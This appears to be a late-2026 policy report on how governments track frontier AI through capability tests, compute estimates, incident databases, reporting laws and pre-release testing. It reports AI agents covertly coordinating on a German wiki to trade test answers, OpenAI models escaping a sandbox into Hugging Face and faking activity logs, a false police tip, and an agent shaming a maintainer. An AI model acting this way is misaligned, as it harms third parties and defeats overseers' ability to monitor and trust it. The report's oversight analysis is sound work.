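UK AISI also measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. Defenders can use this lag to estimate how long they have before attackers can download a model similar to the closed ones. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software. It also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20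 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

CAISI tested one of the same models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a wider range of subjects and found a longer lag.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
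| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |

The lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore ranges from two to eight months, depending on the tests and who chose them. CAISI's figure is a more trustworthy measure of general ability than DeepSeek's, because CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results and included some that are not public. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, close to the 100% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private software test that CAISI built, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. A developer can tune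 a model to well-known benchmarks, and Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected that this had happened with Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026.

Attackers also care about price. A full attempt at UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so $85 buys about 71 attempts with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

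Test results can understate or overstate what a model can do. UK AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so those models are probably a little better than their scores. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company.

Small samples are another weakness, especially when testers are in a hurry. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, came out on 23 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under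 1% to about 45%. In 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software, it never took full control of its target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. This is better evidence of a real gap, although no successes in 41 tasks is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

### Merging many tests into one score

Comparing models across dozens of benchmarks is hard, so CAISI combines the results with a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners developed for comparing students. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

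1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a record of which models solved which tasks. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task.

On that scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI estimates the lag in months by comparing scores like DeepSeek V4 Pro's with those of earlier American models.

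This method can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. Its main weakness is that it treats ability as a single quantity, so a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking can get the same score as one with the opposite profile. The score also depends on the weights chosen for each field. CAISI weights its five fields equally, so an agency preparing for cyberattacks should look at the cyber results separately. Epoch AI's capability index has the same limitation.

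When a model has few test results, its combined score is less certain. CAISI and UK AISI had to estimate Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run.

### Chips, company accounts, papers and people

Outsiders can also estimate how much computing power a developer has. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, that a handful of factories make almost all of the best ones, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Analysts can therefore make one estimate from chip sales and another from data centres, and check them against each other.

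Suppose a company's accounts show that it spent $6 billion on AI servers last year. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the company bought about 150,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 210 megawatts, and an analyst can look for sites of that size in satellite images and planning records. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, running all of them for 90 days would supply about 4.7 × 10^26 operations. If the company uses only a tenth of the chips for its main training run and the rest to serve customers, the run gets a tenth as many operations, but the accounts and satellite images would look the same.

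Company accounts have other gaps. Private companies may publish little, large corporate groups may report AI servers together with other equipment, and a developer that rents its chips will not list them as purchases. Smuggled chips are even harder to find because, as Barnett points out, they may not appear in any formal sales or financial records.

Even an accurate chip count gives only a rough idea of the models that a company can build. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Matching a model that takes 4.7 × 10^26 operations to train today might therefore take between 8 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^26 operations a year from now. Chip counts are also a much better guide to who could train a frontier model than to who could use one, since a few chips may be enough to run it.

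Research papers are less informative than they were when Whittlestone and Clark wrote. In 2020, OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data, and in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws. According to IFP, public disclosure about the science of AI development has since been minimal. Counting papers still helps show which universities and countries are active in a field. But when a leading company publishes less about a line of research, the work may have failed or become too valuable to share.

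Hiring gives clues about a company's direction. A developer that advertises for chip designers or specialists in automated research probably has plans in those areas, although an advertisement can't show whether the plans will succeed. Where senior researchers move may reveal more. Barnett thinks that few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, which would make it difficult for a government to recruit the best of them into a secret project without anyone noticing. Hiring will become a weaker clue as AI takes over more research, because a company could then expand its research without hiring.

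### Incident databases

Incident records document how AI systems behave outside the laboratory. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports and lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards. The monitor's handling of one episode shows that this total is a poor guide to how much has gone wrong.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had taken over an abandoned German wiki. Researchers believed the agents were OpenAI's and had used the site to trade answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The OECD monitor has at least three entries for this episode. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to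 Evade Detection* (2026) puts its start in May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers more than 300 incidents. AI wrote all four summaries, which may explain the conflicting dates. An official could use the monitor to find news stories, but should not treat a rise in entries as a rise in harm.

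The AI Incident Database, an older collection that Whittlestone and Clark cited as an example, covers far more than frontier AI. Incident 1,697, recently on its front page, for example, concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman. MIT analysed the collection and found that about half of the reported incidents involved systems that generate video, voices or images.

News reports also miss technical failures that hurt nobody, and databases can take weeks or months to add a case. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, therefore looks for incidents in posts on the social network X through its Loss of Control Observatory, which UK AISI funds. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026. The posts mentioned AI together with misbehaviour or alarm, and contained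 an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap AI model filtered these down to 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each one out of nine for evidence that an AI system had acted against people's intentions or concealed something. The 895 posts that scored at least five described 698 separate incidents.

Most of the incidents were fairly minor or only partly documented. About 74% scored five, and none scored nine. In the only incident that scored eight, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected its code change. The scoring seems reasonable, since Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other, but that check used only 52 posts.

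Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. But the researchers lack monthly figures on the use of AI agents, which AI companies have. If use grew fivefold, the number of incidents per hour of use stayed about the same.

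Later counts need the same caution. The observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). It had already recorded 319 in the month to 12 March, so much of the rise since June may be a return to an earlier level. Eastern Eye (2026) put the total for the year at more than 1,600 and reported that the observatory considers this an undercount. An incident is counted only if somebody notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X, and most of the people who do this are software developers. A bank or an army whose AI agent misbehaved would be unlikely to post about it.

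METR's much smaller list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. That is mildly reassuring, but an agent that succeeded would be less likely to end up on the list.

### Foreign developers

Reporting laws like those in California, New York and the European Union work best on companies with staff, sales or property within a regulator's reach. A legislature can extend its rules to foreign companies that sell to its citizens, but a Chinese developer that trains a model at home and posts the weights online may have nothing abroad for a regulator to fine or seize. Its records and employees are also in China, so a foreign regulator could hardly check any report the company submitted. Rules tied to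 sales abroad do not apply to a model the company keeps for its own use. OpenAI and Anthropic are also foreign developers to most governments, but their overseas customers and offices give those governments some leverage.

Outsiders can nevertheless examine some Chinese models more closely than American ones. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips in the cloud rather than through DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek could not watch the tests or alter the model during them. CAISI also studies censorship and adoption. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had 10% as many downloads a month after release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage. Downloads are an imperfect measure of adoption, because one download can serve many users or none.

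Governments depend largely on intelligence to learn what Chinese companies have not released. IFP wants the main US intelligence agencies to collect information on Chinese regulators, company executives, leading researchers, developers' computer systems, and the businesses that supply their chips and IT services. A single organisation would bring the work together, and analysts of Chinese technology would have access to all the raw intercepts and reports from human sources. These analysts would warn senior officials when Chinese AI development posed an imminent danger, someone was evading export controls on chips, or a developer was breaking its safety commitments.

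IFP also wants the agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and how they use it. The agencies would use intercepts, human sources, satellite images, infrared sensors and records of the chip supply chain. Any agreement to slow AI development would depend on this work, since inspectors can only visit data centres they know about. IFP compares the task to tracking nuclear material on behalf of international inspectors. The comparison works better for finding the sites than for learning what happens inside them, because heat from a building can show that chips are running but not whether they are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

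Intelligence has its own weaknesses as evidence. Sources can lie, and a government that expects foreign surveillance can hide work or stage it. Agencies must protect their methods, so they may be unable to show their evidence to outside experts or to the other side in a negotiation. Few intelligence officers can judge whether a new training method matters, which is one reason IFP wants the agencies to hire private AI specialists. Giving many more analysts access to raw intelligence should help them notice connections, but it increases the damage one leaker could do.

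### How far public evidence goes

Whittlestone and Clark argued that the technologies with the greatest effect on society would come from research that was already visible. Public evidence is still good enough for some decisions. A hospital preparing for cyberattacks, for example, mainly needs to know what attackers can obtain, and tests of released models measure that directly. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out four days before the planned release of the weights, so defenders had at least a little warning.

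Public evidence is much weaker on who is ahead. CAISI's eight-month lag compares released models, but developers in both countries may have better ones in private. If American developers have a new ability for *a* months before releasing it, and Chinese developers have it for *c* months before releasing it, then Chinese developers first had it 8 + *a* − *c* months after American developers did. That lag is ten months if *a* = 3 and *c* = 1, but five months if *a* = 1 and *c* = 4, and tests of released models can't show which is closer to the truth.

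The same problem affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. IFP reported in August 2026 that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up, while Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend. Anthropic might have spotted a real change early or relied on tests that suited its models, and outsiders could not easily tell which.

Outsiders also cannot see how a company uses a model's abilities. Moonshot announced that Kimi K3 had written a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for chips, and had designed a chip in a single 48-hour run. Clark pointed out that the company did not mention using any of this to train Kimi K3. A government could reasonably conclude that the model can help with AI research, but not that it is already speeding up Moonshot's research.

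Public evidence occasionally exposes something that a company has not disclosed. After the report on the German wiki, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave its data to his AI agent and had it search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki's agents had used. Axios reported that he and other volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. But most of the finds were only a few posts, and the volunteers usually could not tell which company's agents had written them.

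The volunteers could find these traces only because the agents had posted on the open web. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents in the attack on Hugging Face coordinated through one of OpenAI's own file-sharing services, where volunteers could not have read their messages. OpenAI itself disclosed that breach in July.

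## Reports that developers owe to governments

OpenAI had no duty to tell California about that breach, although the state has had a law on AI safety incidents since January 2026. How much a government learns from a reporting law depends on which companies the law covers, what triggers a report, who receives it and how soon it is due.

### The 2023 order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required AI companies to report to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The order covered any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Each company had to report its training plans, its protections against theft, who held the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters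 had to report their location and capacity. A company with 150,000 chips, like the one imagined earlier, would pass 10^26 operations in about 19 days if it used them all for one training run.

Developers had to report once they planned to train a model, so the department could learn of it months before anyone used it. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly filings, but it never finished the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The duty would have been much harder to cancel if Congress had written it into a statute.

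### California, New York and Illinois

California's *SB 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December and copies much of SB 53's text. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's published account of the risks it tests for and what it will do at given thresholds.

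The table compares the Californian and New York laws with the European rules.

| Law | Regular reports | Deadline for incidents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public safety framework; confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every quarter | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
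| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration every two years | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice of large models; framework; detailed report on each model that goes on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

In California the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

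California's SB 53 requires developers to report most types of safety incident only if they cause harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer must report stolen weights or a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only incident it must report even if no harm occurs is a model deceiving it to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it.

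If a thief copied the weights of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the developer would have to report the theft to California only if somebody got hurt. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* points out that a company need not send its summaries quarterly if it specifies "another reasonable schedule." The company sends only a summary of its risk assessment, without the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in either state's law that would let officials check whether a summary is accurate.

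California is still working out how to apply its law. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying, according to Mission Local. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

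### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold a tenth of the American one and gives its regulator more power to question developers. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The developer must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

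A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for what the Act calls "undue delay". Developers that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these deadlines, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can argue about what counts as undue delay.

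Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

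### Internal models and the circular problem

These laws are weakest before a model's release. Kwon and Casper compared the rules as of January 2026 and found three gaps in how they cover internal deployment: their scope is unclear, assessments go out of date, and regulators depend on what companies choose to tell them.

California and New York require a large developer to review its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that term. A company could let hundreds of researchers use a model every day and still call this testing. Neither law specifies which changes to a model require a new disclosure between quarterly summaries, so the developer sets its own criteria.

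It is also unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. The Act counts supplying a system for the developer's "own use" as putting it into service, and Kwon and Casper think this brings most internal models in the EU within its scope. They rely partly on Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, but that recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim that its AI research fits that description. Even if the Act covers a model, the developer owes the AI Office a detailed report only when it places the model on the market. Until then, the office mainly gets a general description of the company's safety procedures.

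Regulators must also know about an internal model before they can ask about it. Kwon and Casper illustrate this problem with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill would let the US Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know that the company had a model large enough to qualify. The bill's ban on deployment would not help, because it applies only when a model is made available outside the company, so a developer could break the law for years without the government noticing.

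Registration will give New York officials a list of large developers to question, but they will not know which models those developers are running. The EU's two-week notice goes further because it covers individual models, although the doubts about purely internal models remain. The revoked American order required companies to report planned training whether or not they intended to release the resulting model.

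Legislators could also replace "extensive" use with a measurable threshold. Kwon and Casper suggest that a company's duties begin once it has used a set total amount of computing power to run a model. Suppose the threshold is 10^24 operations and the model needs 10^12 operations for each token, or fragment of text, that it handles. A company running 10 billion tokens a day would reach the threshold in 100 days, and one running 100 billion would reach it in 10. Officials could check this against computing records, but the measure is crude because a model could do great damage in its first hour or spend months on harmless paperwork. Their alternative is to base duties on what a model does, such as work on sensitive systems, which is closer to the actual risk but harder to verify.

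### Proposals for federal law

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is a U.S. House bill that would create a national system under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other members on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A narrower House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), focuses on dangerous behaviour and abilities. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes filings on the automation of AI research.

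| Proposal | What triggers a report | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; dangerous deception of the developer; harm from a catastrophic risk | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade human control; theft of weights; dangerous cyber or weapons abilities; major automation of AI research; near misses | 7 days; sooner for imminent or continuing danger | Up to $2 million per violation per day |
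| ARI's filings | Automation of AI research and how far people oversee it | Every quarter; 4 business days after a material change | For knowingly false statements or missing records |

Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026, and both will lapse if it does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even if no one is injured. The deadline would run from when the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company could not wait until it was certain. Large developers would also have to register and to send summaries of risks from internal use every quarter, unless the Under Secretary agreed to a different schedule.

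However, the bill does not define loss of control, which may cause trouble. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

The bill's threshold may also become outdated. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that number but not lower it. At the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, the computing power needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year. In two years, a developer could match today's 10^26 model with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations and fall outside the law. ARI proposes letting the regulator adjust the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capabilities.

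Moran's bill avoids this by asking the Commerce Department to set thresholds based on capabilities or other measures. It is also the best of the three at revealing a dangerous model before release, because a developer that discovered a dangerous ability would have to report it. If the bill had been law and Anthropic had recognised Mythos Preview's hacking ability when staff began using the model on 24 February, its report would have been due on 3 March, five weeks before the public announcement.

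ARI's plan borrows from US securities law, which requires public companies to file quarterly accounts and announce important events within four business days. Each developer would report the share of its computing power that goes to autonomous research and the share of AI-produced work that people examine. The analogy is weaker for the four-day filings because nobody has settled what counts as a material change in research automation. In securities law, courts have spent decades deciding which events are material to investors, and shareholders can sue companies that hide them. A regulator could begin with a fixed rule, such as requiring a filing when the autonomous share of computing power rises by ten percentage points.

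Companies often object to the cost of such rules, particularly for small firms. The FRONTIER Act would require quarterly summaries only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. If a reporting team costs $10 million a year, it would add about 3% to the annual development spending of a company that just meets the spending threshold, and 0.3% for one that spends ten times as much. Smaller developers above the computing threshold would still have to report incidents and describe the models they release.

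Duplicate filings are a more reasonable complaint. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own reporting duties on frontier developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Blocking state requirements would reduce paperwork, but states could no longer tighten their rules if Congress failed to act. ARI would accept a federal filing in place of a state one only where the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well.

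### Trade secrets and help to rivals

Developers worry that their reports will help competitors. A company that learns a rival has automated much of its research could conclude that the approach works and is worth copying, even if the report contains no technical detail. The report could also start a race. If each company expects the other to pull ahead, both may cut safety work to keep up.

This objection is strong against publishing everything but much weaker against confidential reports. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. ARI's proposal would keep filings confidential except for public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, which are less useful to competitors. The FRONTIER Act would let companies black out trade secrets in what they publish but require them to give the Under Secretary the full version. A company could then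 keep a training method from its rivals, but it could not cite trade secrecy to withhold a failed safety test from the government.

Confidential reports can still leak, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. The FRONTIER Act allows state attorneys general to receive incident reports and internal-use summaries. If each office had an independent 1% chance of leaking a given report, sharing it with all 50 states as well as the Commerce Department would raise the chance of at least one leak from 1% to about 40% (1 − 0.99^51). It would be safer to send the states a short notice and let them ask for details when an incident affects their residents.

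Some disclosures help rivals improve their safeguards, which the public should welcome. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes by their own models within days of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. A company that learns how another's safeguards failed can look for the same weakness in its own. This does little to help it build a more capable model, so a government could pass on such warnings quickly while withholding figures on research automation.

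### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* dates the hacking to between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

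A California emergency official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured. KQED reported that the law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this is less clear, because the exclusion applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. California could perhaps have demanded a report on that basis, but it would also have had to show that the deception revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

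Reuters' sources said OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face's post, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The table therefore counts each reporting deadline from 16 July, although OpenAI may have needed a few more days to connect the attack to its own test.

| Law or bill | Would it have required a report? | Deadline |
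|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, according to the state | None; 31 July if it had applied |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, because it was not yet in force | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 21 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as a loss of control | 19 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Very probably | 23 July |

OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, so even the strictest of these deadlines would have given officials only two days' notice, and Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then. Earlier signs could have been more useful, as Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. If that activity supported a reasonable belief that the company had lost control of a model, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report more than a month before the intrusion. OpenAI could have argued that odd behaviour during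 a test was not a loss of control, so whether it had to report might have depended on the missing definition.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to Constantin. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The change would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would miss other ways a model under test can affect outsiders.

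### The false police tip

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did little harm, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

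Probably none of the laws in the table on state and European rules required the developer to report the tip. Nobody was injured, and a single tip that the police treated as spam hardly counts as a serious incident under the European rules. OpenAI's proposed amendment would not have covered it either, because sending a message through a public form does not breach anyone's security.

The federal bills might not have covered it either. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, and Anthropic has not published how much computing power it used to train this one. If training took fewer than 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act's incident rule would not apply to the model. Moran's bill would apply only if the Commerce Department had put the model on its list, and officials might reasonably have left a small one off. A better incident rule would cover every model that a large developer runs, since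 even a weak model can send false information to the police.

Shorter deadlines would have made little difference, because they start only when the developer finds out. Suppose that Anthropic took 60 days to notice the tip. With a 15-day deadline, a report could arrive 75 days after the event. A 72-hour deadline would save 12 days, while halving the time to detection would save 30. In this respect, OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models under test is a better idea than a shorter deadline.

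The reports would also not have gone to the organizations that needed them. The Philadelphia police needed to know that the tip was false, and Hugging Face needed to know whose agents were in its systems. Neither federal bill would generally require a developer to tell the victim. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would report directly to law enforcement only if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

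### Selective reporting and whistleblowers

Some companies will find it cheaper to hide an incident than to report it. Suppose a report would cost a company $100 million in lost business. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not deter it from hiding the incident, even if it was certain to be caught. Under the FRONTIER Act, 200 days of concealment could bring a fine of $200 million, so hiding the incident would make financial sense only if the chance of discovery was below 50%. Getting caught would also damage the company's reputation.

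Moran's bill tries to reduce the risk to developers of reporting honestly. With narrow exceptions, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and governments could not use the information to regulate or punish that developer. They could still act to prevent a danger, and they could bring a case with evidence from another source. This should encourage candour, but it may go too far. A regulator that read about the same careless practice in five reports could not rely on them to write a rule against it. Under ARI's more limited version, a truthful disclosure alone would never lead to a penalty but could lead to an examination or stricter reporting duties.

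Whistleblowers make concealment more likely to fail. If protecting them raised the chance of discovery from 30% to 60%, the expected fine in the example would rise from $60 million to $120 million, and reporting would become cheaper than concealment. An employee can also solve the circular problem by telling a regulator that an internal model exists, which gives officials a reason to use their power to demand documents.

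SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another team who comes across a problem by chance does not qualify. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but this is of limited use when the state does not think the company had to report anything, as with the Hugging Face intrusion.

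New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect far more people than SB 53 because it covers current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job. They could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. Covering such dangers is especially valuable because much of what worries AI researchers is legal. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, and a company could not use an employment contract to remove these rights. Like the reporting bills, the bill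 had not become law by early December 2026.

Even well-protected employees can report only what they know, and companies keep secrets from their own staff. If AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will be able to see problems. Some employees who do see problems will stay silent because they own shares in the company or fear that no other developer will hire them.

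## Government testing of models before release

A government that can run an unreleased model itself depends less on company filings or worried employees. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this in the United States, and UK AISI does it in Britain. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

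### From agreement to findings

Testing depends on agreements with developers, because no federal law specifically requires them to hand over a model before release. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, reached its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In May 2026 it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the first two to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. An agreement needs to specify who may use the model, how testers will guard it against theft, and what they may disclose.

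The developer then provides access, and the kind of access affects the result. Suppose a model could complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its safeguards make it refuse 95 of them. Testers who use the customers' version will see at most five successes, while a thief who steals the weights and removes the safeguards will have a model that can complete all 60. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers still need the customers' version to find out how easily someone can get round the safeguards. CAISI's agreements also allow tests in classified facilities, where officials can use secret knowledge of weapons or software flaws without showing it to the company.

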